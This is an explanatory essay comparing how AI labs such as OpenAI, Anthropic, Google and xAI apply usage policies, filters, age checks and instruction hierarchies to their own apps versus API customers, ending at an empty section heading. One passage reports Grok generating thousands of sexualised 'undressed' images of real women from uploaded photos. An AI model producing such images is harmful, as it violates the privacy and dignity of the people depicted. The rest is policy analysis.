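# Do AI labs hold their own products to the same safety rules as their API customers?

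## How a lab sells the same model in its own app and to other companies

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and each earns money from its models in two ways. First, it offers apps built on its own model under its own name. These are called first-party products, and they include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Second, it sells access to the model to other companies, called API customers, which build their own apps on it. Their software uses an application programming interface, or API, to send requests to the lab's model and receive the answers. The person who uses the finished app is the end user, whether the lab or an API customer built it.

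*AI Neutrality*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026), divides every AI product into an application and the model beneath it. The paper cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These large suppliers of models to app companies also run some of the most popular apps, so a startup that buys a model from OpenAI may compete with ChatGPT. OpenAI also sets safety rules for that startup. Whether OpenAI follows the same rules itself depends on what counts as a safety rule.

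### One request, two routes

Someone who asks how many painkiller tablets are too many could be a careful parent, a student writing an essay, or a person in distress. They could type the question into ChatGPT or into a homework-help app from a small startup that buys its model from OpenAI.

OpenAI uses what it knows about a ChatGPT account to predict whether the user is under 18. The signals include general conversation topics, hours of use and the age of the account. When OpenAI introduced the system, it said the user's stated age was also a signal. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, accounts predicted to belong to someone under 18 are moved into ChatGPT for Teens, a version with less graphic violence and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play. An adult wrongly classed as under 18 can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside firm, which gives OpenAI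 a date of birth or an age estimate but not the document. OpenAI controls this whole process, and users can see their age category in the settings.

In the homework app, the startup decides whether users need an account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says they generally should, and that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. OpenAI doesn't receive what the startup learns about its users unless the startup passes it on. One way to do so is through the safety identifier, a scrambled version of a username or email address that lets OpenAI tell one end user from another without learning who they are. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it, and it contains no information about the user's age.

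The app builder writes a system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation and sets how the model behaves. Users normally don't see it. The startup might tell the model to help with schoolwork and decline everything else. OpenAI writes the system prompt for ChatGPT and can use it to change the manner of the whole app. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a "Personality System Prompt Update" from January 2026 that made one model's default tone more conversational.

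Higher-ranking instructions can override the startup's prompt, though. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's own "system" messages come next, followed by the API customer's "developer" messages (what most people would call the startup's system prompt), the user's requests, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI may insert its own message above the startup's, and the startup may not know about it.

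The two routes differ most clearly in how they filter input. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that ChatGPT uses automated tools, including an internal version of the company's moderation software, to check what users type and upload. When the tools find a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply. API customers can use the public version of that software for free, but it is optional and only returns scores. OpenAI tells developers that "The model still generates normally", so it is up to them to act on the scores.

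OpenAI runs some of its own filters on API traffic. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and it may block an individual identifier over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material. The startup learns of these checks mainly through errors, delays and warning emails. A question about painkillers would probably pass these checks.

Then the request reaches the model. An API customer names the model it wants in each request, whereas ChatGPT may choose for the user. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that moved conversations showing signs of acute distress to models better able to handle them, so which model answers the painkiller question could depend on what the person had written before. The models available on the two routes can also differ. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and made no change to the API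 at that time, while an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 went to both. Even when the model's name is the same, only testing can show whether it answers the same way on both routes. Nobody outside OpenAI sees the model's full hidden reasoning on either route, though a summary may appear.

OpenAI checks ChatGPT's replies with the same kind of tools that it applies to the questions. The startup decides for itself whether to check an answer before showing it. But if OpenAI suspects a particular user, it may hold back the text while it runs a further check, and send nothing if the text fails the check.

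Both companies may now hold a record. ChatGPT keeps a chat until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. OpenAI may also train models on the chat, depending on the user's settings. For the API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and does not train on the data unless the customer opts in. Some customers can get approval for "Zero Data Retention", which keeps the content of their requests out of those logs. In return, they become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still retains images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse, and it can withdraw a model from the arrangement for a particular customer, with written notice, to investigate severe risks. The startup decides how long to keep its own records.

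Human review comes last. When OpenAI's systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it in context, including the surrounding messages and behaviour over time. For ChatGPT and its other consumer services, OpenAI lists four reasons why staff or contractors may open a user's content: abuse or security investigations, support, legal matters, and improving the models unless the user has opted out. The list is shorter for API data, which OpenAI employees may access only for engineering support, possible abuse and legal compliance, according to a policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that keeps dated copies of company policies. The startup can also appoint its own reviewers, and OpenAI advises it to have a person check outputs before use wherever possible.

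When the startup uses OpenAI's model, the two companies therefore split knowledge that OpenAI holds alone for ChatGPT. OpenAI has the classifiers and trained reviewers but may not be able to tell one end user from another. The startup may know that the person asking about painkillers is fifteen but have nobody on duty to read the message.

### Four layers of safety rules

People who argue over whether a lab follows its own rules often have different things in mind, so it helps to separate the usage policy, the model's training, the safeguards around the model and the product's design.

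A usage policy is a lab's published list of what people may not do with its models. Labs make these policies binding by writing them into their terms of service or model licences, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers' policies. They commonly ban uses such as fraud, harassment and malware. The policies govern what users and customers do, and OpenAI's policy covers both ChatGPT and the API.

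Training governs how the model behaves. Klyman calls the standard for this behaviour a model behaviour policy and notes that it usually goes well beyond the usage policy. Many labs, for example, train their models to be polite but do not forbid anyone to produce a rude sentence. OpenAI's Model Spec is a model behaviour policy, and in places it differs between OpenAI's own products and the API. Some of its principles, such as never helping to create weapons of mass destruction, apply wherever the models run. Others, such as giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, are commitments only for OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages API customers to follow these too but does not require it, because they may not make sense in every case. The Spec is also partly a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match it.

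Safeguards are the technical and human measures that prevent or detect harmful use, such as filters, age checks, logs and reviewers, whether a lab offers the model in its own app or sells it to other companies. A lab can share some of these with developers and keep others to itself. When OpenAI released teen-safety policies for developers to build into their own filters, it said the policies "do not reflect the full extent" of its internal policies or safeguards.

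Product design covers the rest, such as whether the app remembers earlier conversations, whether a parent can change its settings, and what a user can type. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes this distinction, stating that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product" and listing memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the other parts that matter.

ChatGPT and the homework app can have identical usage policies and still differ in training, safeguards and design. ChatGPT is not necessarily the safer of the two. If the startup replaced its text box with a menu of school subjects, similar to something OpenAI suggests to developers, users could not ask the app about painkillers.

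### Lab, model host and app builder

An AI product involves three roles. The lab trains the model, the model host runs it and controls access to it, and the app builder designs the product that end users see and decides how that product uses the model. OpenAI fills all three roles in ChatGPT. Economists call it vertical integration when one company is both host and builder. When a startup buys access through OpenAI's API, OpenAI is still the lab and the host, but the startup is the builder.

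A cloud company can also run a lab's model. In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan described Anthropic's Claude as built into Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and OpenAI's GPT-5 as built into Microsoft's Azure. If a startup's app uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic trained the model, Amazon runs it, and the startup provides the app. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all make their own models and apps, which complicates what otherwise looks like a natural test of whether separating these roles improves accountability.

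It is harder to tell whose rules apply when another company distributes a lab's model. Klyman found that contracts between labs and distributors often restrict use, but that it was unclear how far those contracts changed the lab's published policy. The data company Databricks has reproduced OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), a version since replaced, in its own documentation. This suggests that distributors can pass on a lab's policy along with its model, but it doesn't show who checks for breaches.

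Two other cases make this distinction less clear. Labs publish some models as open weights, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. Whoever runs one of them hosts it, and no requests pass through OpenAI. Outsiders can also build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, inside ChatGPT. They write the instructions, but OpenAI owns the surrounding product, scans the GPTs for problems and can stop their distribution.

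### What "the same rules" could mean

In the weakest sense, a lab's own app and its customers' apps have the same rules if one usage policy names both or two policies forbid the same things. Anyone can check this by reading the policies, but readers can learn little about practice this way, since a lab may publish a prohibition and not enforce it. Klyman reports that only three of the ten leading developers whose policies Stanford researchers catalogued in 2023 disclosed how they enforced them.

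Under a stricter reading, a lab would have to apply the same safeguards in its own app and through its API, so the painkiller question would go through equivalent filters, age checks and reviewers in both. This is harder for outsiders to verify, and it may not be desirable everywhere. An age check that makes sense in ChatGPT would be pointless in a tool that only a hospital's pharmacists can open.

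One can instead ask for the same outcomes for end users. It then doesn't matter who runs the filter, as long as a fifteen-year-old is about as likely to get a safe answer from the homework app as from ChatGPT. The two companies might need quite different safeguards to achieve this, because they know different things about the user. Policy documents can't show whether the outcomes match, so someone would have to test the finished products.

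The startup's app and ChatGPT also face different consequences for a breach. If requests from the startup's app repeatedly reach OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the startup's access to the model. ChatGPT has no separate host that could do this, because OpenAI both runs the model and owns the app. A penalty would have to come from OpenAI's own management, or from courts, regulators or users who leave.

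## The main answers and where they disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish one usage policy for both their apps and their APIs, which on its own suggests that the rules are the same. Some critics say the labs exempt themselves. Other people think apps and API customers should have different rules, or object mainly to a company policing its own competitors.

### One policy for everyone

OpenAI describes its October 2025 policy revision as "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use the Claude app or Claude Code (its programming tool), developers who use the API, companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider, and the end users of what those companies build. Anthropic calls its main prohibitions "Universal Usage Standards" and applies them to every user and every use.

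One argument for a single policy is that a fake intimate image hurts the person in it equally whether someone made it in a lab's app or a startup's. If a lab banned such images in only one of these places, people who wanted to make them would switch to the other. A single policy also replaces the heavier rules that once applied only to API customers. OpenAI required those customers to register their apps until November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

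This answer is mostly about users, though. OpenAI could apply the same rules to ChatGPT users and API customers and still place no limits on itself as the builder of ChatGPT.

### Labs exempt themselves

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, Anthropic quietly made the model less capable for customers who were developing their own AI software or hardware. The official purpose was to stop foreign adversaries and rival labs from using Anthropic's models to improve their own technology. After protests, Anthropic said it would at least tell customers when they were getting a weaker model.

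Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, called this "the opposite of the safe path" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He objected that Anthropic, as the leading lab, was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. On this view, the restriction doesn't stop the frontier of AI from advancing and leaves more of the power with one company.

Critics make a similar complaint about the labs' contracts. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points to a term that bars Anthropic's customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service". Brookings reads this as broad enough to cover apps as well as models. Anthropic sells a coding app and tools for legal and financial work, so under that reading it could cut off customers who build similar products.

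OpenAI's restriction is narrower. Customers can develop products with its models but can't use the models or their outputs to train a substitute for OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents the current wording as a clarification of existing restrictions. OpenAI also gives a safety reason for the rule, saying that training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a serious reply to the charge of hypocrisy, because OpenAI can add safeguards to its own next model but can't be sure a customer will do so. But it doesn't fully explain why the rule covers only substitutes, since a model that doesn't compete with OpenAI's products could lack safeguards too.

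### Different products need different rules

Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, because their work can require information that most people asking for it have no legitimate need for. A security tester, for example, may need to know how to break into a client's network. Anthropic may also tailor a government customer's contract to that customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining protections adequate. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions to its policy case by case, after looking at the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards.

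Labs also set stricter rules for some products than for others. Anthropic requires every public-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, and it has additional guidelines for products that serve minors. Neither would apply to an accounting firm's internal tool.

The argument for different safeguards is that they should depend on what each company can see and control. OpenAI sees less of a hospital's app than of ChatGPT, while the hospital knows its own users. Customers also vary in competence, since a bank with a compliance department and a student with a weekend project can buy the same model. One set of safeguards would probably be too strict for the hospital or too loose for the student. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure that they follow its terms and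 that the product is safe at scale.

But this argument doesn't show that the present differences are the right ones. In early 2024 the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, complained in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* that labs gave their own apps extra filters that users could not change, but required almost nothing of API customers. It expected the vast majority of generative AI use to come through other companies' apps. It also doubted that labs could honour their 2023 safety commitments to the White House if their customers didn't have to include any safety features.

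The think tank proposed a single safety framework for first-party and third-party apps. Labs would turn on content moderation for API customers by default, and customers who wanted it off would have to justify the request. Even then, the lab would keep access to the inputs and outputs for a limited time. End users could report problems to the lab as well as to the app builder, because a builder that is breaking the rules has no incentive to report itself. Congress would make both the lab and the app builder bear some of the liability.

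Part of the complaint is out of date because OpenAI now checks some API traffic itself, but the company has not adopted the default the think tank wanted.

The Center for American Progress acknowledged that closer supervision also has a drawback. Facebook's limited monitoring of outside apps contributed to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside company abused its access to the platform. But Apple approves every app before it enters the App Store, and this has led to complaints about competition. A lab that supervised its customers more closely might protect their end users better, but it would also gain power over companies that compete with it.

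### A company should not police its competitors

Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a lab sometimes has good reason to refuse or slow down service, for example to stop a criminal group or a spammer. They worry that a lab with a financial interest in apps also has bad reasons to do so. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, object to labs using control of the model to limit other companies' apps, but not to labs building their own. They call the conflict of interest "an invitation to abuse".

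Even when a lab acts in good faith, restricting a competitor's access can damage trust in safety measures generally. An employee who reviews a coding startup may honestly believe that it is dangerous. But the lab stands to gain if the startup loses access, and the startup may have no way to examine the lab's evidence, so even a fair decision will look suspicious. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote in a comment quoted by Fortune that the Fable 5 policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder potential competitors, and said that its sudden rule changes had made developers wary of building on any single lab's model.

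Some of these critics have interests of their own. The Decoder quotes the investor Martin Casado, who predicted in April 2026 that only the companies that make the most powerful models would eventually have access to them. Casado sits on the board of Cursor, a coding startup that buys Anthropic's models and competes with Claude Code. Cursor would benefit from limits on what labs can refuse, just as labs benefit from their freedom to refuse, though this doesn't make the prediction wrong.

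Competition between labs might make the conflict matter less. Brookings notes that a startup cut off by one lab can currently move to another with an equally capable model, or to a cheap open model from China. But it adds that the few leading labs are all moving into business apps and might all enforce similar exclusions. Switching can help a startup that was refused unfairly, but a dangerous customer can also use it to get around a justified refusal.

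### Which answers can be true together

OpenAI and Anthropic say that one policy covers everyone, but also that safeguards should vary. These claims are compatible if the policy sets out what is forbidden and the safeguards depend on the risk of each use. Exceptions make the policy less than universal, since an approved partner may do things that it forbids to others.

The claim that one policy covers everyone is also consistent with Howard's criticism, but only if the claim is about users. If it means that Anthropic accepts the limits it places on its customers, Howard and Anthropic can't both be right.

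Someone who worries about conflicts of interest can agree that a hospital and a homework app need different safeguards, and still not want a lab that competes with its customers to decide which differences are reasonable. That person doesn't have to believe that labs exempt themselves, because a lab could follow all its own rules and still enforce them more harshly against a rival.

That worry is harder to reconcile with the Center for American Progress's framework, which would have labs supervise their customers more closely. Addressing the worry while keeping the closer supervision would probably require someone other than the lab to make some of the decisions, or at least to hear appeals.

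### What would settle the disagreement

The disagreement comes down to six questions:

1. Whom do the rules bind? The labs' answer is stronger if they have published commitments that cover their own products and staff, especially if an outsider can enforce them. It is weaker if the policies restrict only customers and users, or if a lab reserves for itself something it forbids to them. Silence proves little either way, because a lab may have strict internal rules that it doesn't publish.

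2. Do the differences favour the lab? To answer this, one has to ask who gains from each difference and what reason the lab gives. Extra safeguards that make ChatGPT less convenient but protect its users would support the case for different rules. Restrictions that fall mainly on competitors, with no matching reduction in risk, would support the critics. Counting the differences is not enough, since several small burdens on ChatGPT would not make up for one rule that shut a startup out of its market.

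3. Does the model behave differently in the app and through the API? Testers can send the same requests both ways and compare the answers. They need to use the same version of the model and repeat each request, because a model can answer one question in several ways. A consistent gap would be evidence against equal treatment in practice. If there were no gap, that would help the labs' case but not prove it, because end users see a finished app with its own instructions and filters.

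4. Does a breach cost a lab what it costs a customer? The best evidence would be pairs of similar breaches, one in a lab's app and one in a customer's. If the lab restricted its own feature as quickly and as severely as it restricted the customer, that would suggest equal treatment. If the customer lost access over something that the lab left running in its own app, it would suggest the opposite. Such pairs may be hard to find. The Center for American Progress reported in 2024 that outsiders could not tell whether labs were actively enforcing their terms against API customers.

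5. Are safety reasons for refusing access sincere? A refusal alone can't show this, because a lab may have commercial reasons to do the same thing. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest models for its own products. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* likewise finds Anthropic's restrictions understandable on economic grounds and considers its justification for them the unusual part. Evidence of sincerity would include a lab refusing customers who don't compete with it, giving up substantial revenue, or accepting the same restriction in its own work. It would count against the lab if it refused only rivals, changed its reasons, or soon sold the same capability in its own app. Motives can also be mixed. When OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, it said it could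 not trust the new owner, SpaceX, to follow its terms, and cited earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies. It also mentioned its greater accountability as models become more capable. SpaceX owns xAI, so OpenAI was refusing a competitor as well.

6. Would it help to separate the model host from the app builder? It would if hosts acted faster against outside builders than against their own apps, or if each company caught failures that the other had missed. It would not if the two companies blamed each other, or if neither knew enough about the end user to notice the danger. Cases in which an outside host was involved and harm still went unchecked would be especially useful, because they would show whether the host lacked the information, the power or the incentive to act. The answer also affects which remedy makes sense. Brookings argues that banning labs from the app market "makes no sense",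 because they bring useful skills to it, and prefers a neutrality rule that would let them stay.

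## Whom the published rules bind

Labs write their usage policies for the people and companies that use their models, and these policies don't clearly cover the apps a lab builds itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have made separate promises about how their models will behave in their own products, but they write, interpret and revise those promises themselves.

### The current policies compared

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each have one usage policy for both their apps and their API. OpenAI's latest policy took effect on 20 November 2026, and its *Service terms* (2026) add conditions for particular products. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), published under the name SpaceXSI, applies to "anyone using our Service, including consumers, developers and businesses". Google has a general list of prohibited uses for its generative AI, but its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) set further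 rules for developers.

| Lab and date of text | Who must comply | One text for apps and API? | Extra duties for builders | Exceptions the lab can grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Whoever uses its services | Yes, with separate service terms | Ensure that end users follow the API documentation; involve a licensed professional in tools that give licensed advice; get approval before reselling direct access to models | Case-by-case exceptions for chosen partners; approval for national security, intelligence and police work |
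| Anthropic, in force November 2026 | Anyone who submits inputs, including the end users of customers' products | Yes | Tell users of public chatbots that they are talking to an AI; have a qualified person review high-risk advice and decisions; follow extra guidelines for products that serve minors | Adjusted safeguards for approved cybersecurity and life-science users; tailored contracts for governments |
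| Google, 23 March 2026 (API terms) | Developers, for professional or business purposes | No, the API terms come on top of a general policy | Choose suitable safety settings; keep the app away from under-18s; give no medical advice | Approval of apps with looser safety settings |
| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | Anyone who uses the service | Yes | Few: don't sell outputs that break the policy or pass off xAI's service as one's own | Written consent to get around safeguards |

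Developers who build on a model have most of the extra duties because they expose other people to its output. Under Anthropic's policy, a business that uses Claude to recommend a medical treatment or reject a job applicant must have a qualified person review the output before using it. That person needs the authority to change it, and the business must tell the patient or applicant that AI was involved.

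OpenAI also gives its API customers a financial reason to use its filters. It normally protects them against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, but withdraws that protection if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant filtering or safety feature.

Google lets developers choose the safety settings for their app, but it may review an app with looser settings before allowing it. This review is the closest thing in the four texts to the approval process that OpenAI once ran for every app.

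Meta and Microsoft are harder to compare with these labs. In 2024 Klyman found that Meta put its use restrictions into the licence for its Llama models. Those restrictions bind anyone who accepts the licence, who can then run the model without going through Meta. Microsoft also distributes other labs' models through Azure, where private contracts may change the published rules.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared what five AI companies prohibited in November 2025. They listed every clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, and looked for counterparts in the others. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 of the broad categories in their summary, OpenAI's covered 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8, and xAI's 7.

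These counts are a rough guide at best. The researchers took the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings, which favours those two companies. They also recorded no weapons clause for xAI, although the January 2025 and August 2026 versions of its policy both ban developing biological and chemical weapons. More importantly, the categories concern what users may do, so a lab could score 15 out of 15 without accepting any limit on its own apps.

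The study found that Google's API terms restrict professional advice, but its general list of prohibited uses does not. A developer therefore accepts a restriction that may not apply to someone who uses the Gemini app.

### Exceptions for governments and chosen partners

Some customers have different rules from the published ones. OpenAI bans national security, law enforcement and intelligence work without its review and approval. Each approval covers only the specified partner, use and conditions, and may require written terms. OpenAI says approved customers must still keep human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and respect its limits on mass domestic surveillance. When OpenAI revised the policy in November 2026, it also kept any express permissions already in customers' agreements.

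Anthropic's policy bans weapons development, battlefield management and predictive policing. But the company can tailor its contracts with governments, and the policy sets no public minimum for the restrictions those contracts must contain.

xAI may let someone circumvent its safeguards with its "official written consent". xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) asked only for the company's "official blessing", so the newer text at least requires a record.

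There may be good reasons for any particular exception, but outsiders usually can't see the contracts. Klyman warned that a company in a restricted industry could negotiate permission while regulators and the public still believed the published policy applied. A startup also can't tell from the policy whether the lab has offered a larger customer easier terms.

### "Anyone who submits inputs"

Anthropic's policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services". Taken literally, this includes Anthropic's own staff. An Anthropic engineer who asks Claude to write malware is submitting an input, and the team that writes the Claude app's system prompt arguably is too.

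But the rest of the policy doesn't fit that reading well. Anthropic enforces it by warning users or by slowing, limiting, suspending or ending their access. It could do this to an employee, but it is unlikely to cut off its own access to its model, and a company can't make a contract with itself. Anthropic also forbids people to bypass Claude's safeguards, or to train another AI model on its outputs, without "prior authorization from Anthropic", which Anthropic can always give itself.

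Anthropic also seems to have written its chatbot rule with its customers in mind, even though Claude is a public chatbot too. When builders disclose that a public chatbot is an AI, they don't have to name "Anthropic, Claude, or the model used", which is useful only to a company that sells Claude under another name.

The rules in OpenAI's policy begin with "Your use of OpenAI services must follow these Usage Policies", as they did in the October 2025 version. "Your" refers to the user or customer. However, some later sentences don't mention a user. For example, the rule that OpenAI tools "must not be used to endanger anyone under 18" could, on its own, cover how OpenAI designs ChatGPT.

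OpenAI also describes its own work in the policy, saying that it builds age-appropriate safeguards, protects privacy when it monitors users, and will work to put things right if someone successfully appeals. These statements are closer to promises than anything in Anthropic's opening definition, but they are general, and OpenAI gives no standard by which a user could show that it had broken one.

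The wording matters most when a lab's own app produces something that the lab forbids. In the winter of 2025–26, people uploaded photographs of women to Grok and asked it to undress them. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of at least 20,000 sexualised images since 25 December 2025. xAI's 2025 policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, and the 2026 version explicitly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons". Under both versions, the person who asks for such a picture breaks the policy, but neither version requires xAI to stop Grok from making it.

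One reason for writing policies this way is legal protection. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) treats OpenAI's October 2025 revision as part of an effort to insulate the company from liability for what ChatGPT tells its users. Under OpenAI's service terms, people who build customised GPTs inside ChatGPT are "solely responsible" for output based on their material, and users of Dots, OpenAI's own personal agents, are responsible for what the agents do. OpenAI therefore passes much of the responsibility for its own app to users, as it does to customers who use its models elsewhere.

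OpenAI's service terms say that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This is a warning to users, so OpenAI did not break a promise by launching ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Davidson and colleagues called the terms "somewhat at odds" with the new product, which is true in a commercial sense.

Almost every company writes its terms of service for its customers, so texts like these don't show that labs ignore their own prohibitions.

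### What the labs promise about their own products

OpenAI's Model Spec includes three commitments that the company makes in its own name and that apply wherever its models run. OpenAI says that nobody should use its models to facilitate severe harms such as terrorism or child abuse, that humanity should stay in control of how AI is used, and that it will safeguard people's privacy.

OpenAI adds three commitments for its own consumer products. It promises users easy access to safety-critical information and transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It also promises that customisation won't override any principle above the "guideline" level, the lowest in its ranking of instructions, unless the law requires it.

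In its 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI also highlights its promise never to use system messages in first-party products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

In this case, OpenAI holds itself to stricter rules than its API customers. ChatGPT's users benefit from the extra promises, and API customers remain free to build things that those promises would obstruct, such as a debating app that always argues one side. OpenAI points out that people can always get a transparent experience from its own apps, which is a fair point about choice but also promotes ChatGPT.

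The promises are weaker than they look in one respect, because no other company has authority over OpenAI's instructions. A startup's instructions rank below OpenAI's, but in ChatGPT, OpenAI sets the root-level and system-level instructions and may also act as the developer.

The root rules provide some protection, because even an OpenAI system message can't override them. If the ChatGPT team wanted the model to break one, OpenAI would have to change the rule, and outsiders might notice the change in the public text. But the public version may leave out details, and OpenAI decides when to revise it.

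Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its constitution for Claude, which it uses in training to shape the model's behaviour. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the constitution's hierarchy as "Anthropic, operators, and users", where operators are the companies and developers that deploy Claude.

That hierarchy alone does not determine whether Anthropic's own product teams count as operators or as Anthropic when they write prompts. If the team behind the Claude app counts as an operator, Claude should give its instructions the same weight as a startup's, but if the team counts as Anthropic, its instructions outrank every customer's.

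Outsiders can check part of this because, as Lawfare notes, Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude. A customer could look through them for instructions that Claude would refuse to take from anyone else. Lawfare reproduces a harmless example, which tells Claude to leave out bullet points and bold text when a user asks it to.

The constitution doesn't contain all of Anthropic's guidance. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the company also gives Claude supplementary instructions on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Anthropic promised to be open about cases where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's vision, but it decides which cases to report. One place it can do so is in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models.

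Labs also have safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and what precautions they will take. These frameworks clearly concern the labs' own conduct, but they deal mainly with the model. ChatGPT and a customer's app may share the same model, so the frameworks settle few questions about whether the two apps are treated equally.

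Anyone can compare these documents with what the models do and publicise a difference, but enforcing them is harder. If OpenAI breaks the Model Spec, a ChatGPT user may have to show that doing so also broke a law, such as one against misleading consumers.

### When every app needed approval

OpenAI's early rules for app builders are a better test than the current wording, because OpenAI later built the kind of app those rules restricted.

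When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, customers could not release an app until it had passed a "production review". Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the app was, who would use it and how the builder planned to prevent misuse. OpenAI considered apps that produced large amounts of text from any prompt "especially susceptible to misuse". It preferred apps with limits on their topics, a content filter, active monitoring or a person checking the output.

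In *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for developers, Tingiris (2021) warned that the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow an app was to go through its review. OpenAI published guidelines but kept changing them. In February 2021, for instance, it clarified that it would not permit apps that generate tweets or Instagram posts. When it opened the API more widely that November, it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

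Chatbots were a particular concern. Customers could not use the API for open-ended chatbots, according to an undated answer on OpenAI's developer forum (*Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*), because the risks of users becoming attached, misusing the chatbot or asking it for medical or legal advice were "too high".

The official guidelines were slightly less strict. In *Safety guidance*, another forum thread from the GPT-3 period, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff called open-ended chatbots "a disallowed use case". A developer then quoted the guidelines, under which OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots with "extremely strong controls" on their topics. General friendship bots faced a very high bar, and OpenAI did not allow flirtatious or sexual ones. A developer who wanted to release a chatbot that could discuss anything had little chance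 of approval.

In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that OpenAI had changed its rules halfway through a project and no longer allowed the planned product. The developer argued that a game character could hardly cause the harm OpenAI feared, and suspected that OpenAI had banned romantic conversation to avoid bad publicity.

A reply in the thread listed false medical information, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence among the dangers. The guidelines were meant to reduce these dangers by limiting chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose". Another developer reported that a general chatbot, tested without filters, answered that a racist word wasn't racist. This is one anecdote, but it shows that OpenAI had a real reason for concern.

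### Project December

The best-known project hurt by these rules was Project December, a website by the game developer Jason Rohrer. He had used GPT-3 to make a friendly chatbot called Samantha, after the AI in the film *Her*, and let visitors create chatbots with other personalities.

One visitor, Joshua Barbeau, made a simulation of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease in 2012. Fagone reported the story in July 2021. Barbeau began confiding in the chatbot within 15 minutes and broke down in tears after a few hours. When he woke from a short sleep, the virtual Jessica was still there.

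The story brought Project December a lot of attention, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI replied that it was concerned people could train their chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. It wanted Rohrer to restrict the project and add an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and at the start of September 2021 OpenAI told him he would lose access to GPT-3. Samantha ran on weaker models for a while before Rohrer shut it down.

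Rohrer thought adults should be free to talk to an AI for their own purposes. He called the idea that such chatbots could be dangerous "laughable" and said the conversations were too private to monitor. OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment from The Register, which first reported the dispute.

OpenAI had no consumer chatbot in 2021, so it was not shutting down a competitor. Besides objecting to the project's open-endedness, it asked for monitoring. It now monitors ChatGPT with automated tools, so on that point it has accepted for its own app what it demanded of Rohrer. Barbeau's reaction also suggests that OpenAI was right to think people could become attached to a chatbot, though the attachment may not have harmed him.

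### From the end of app review to a "universal" policy

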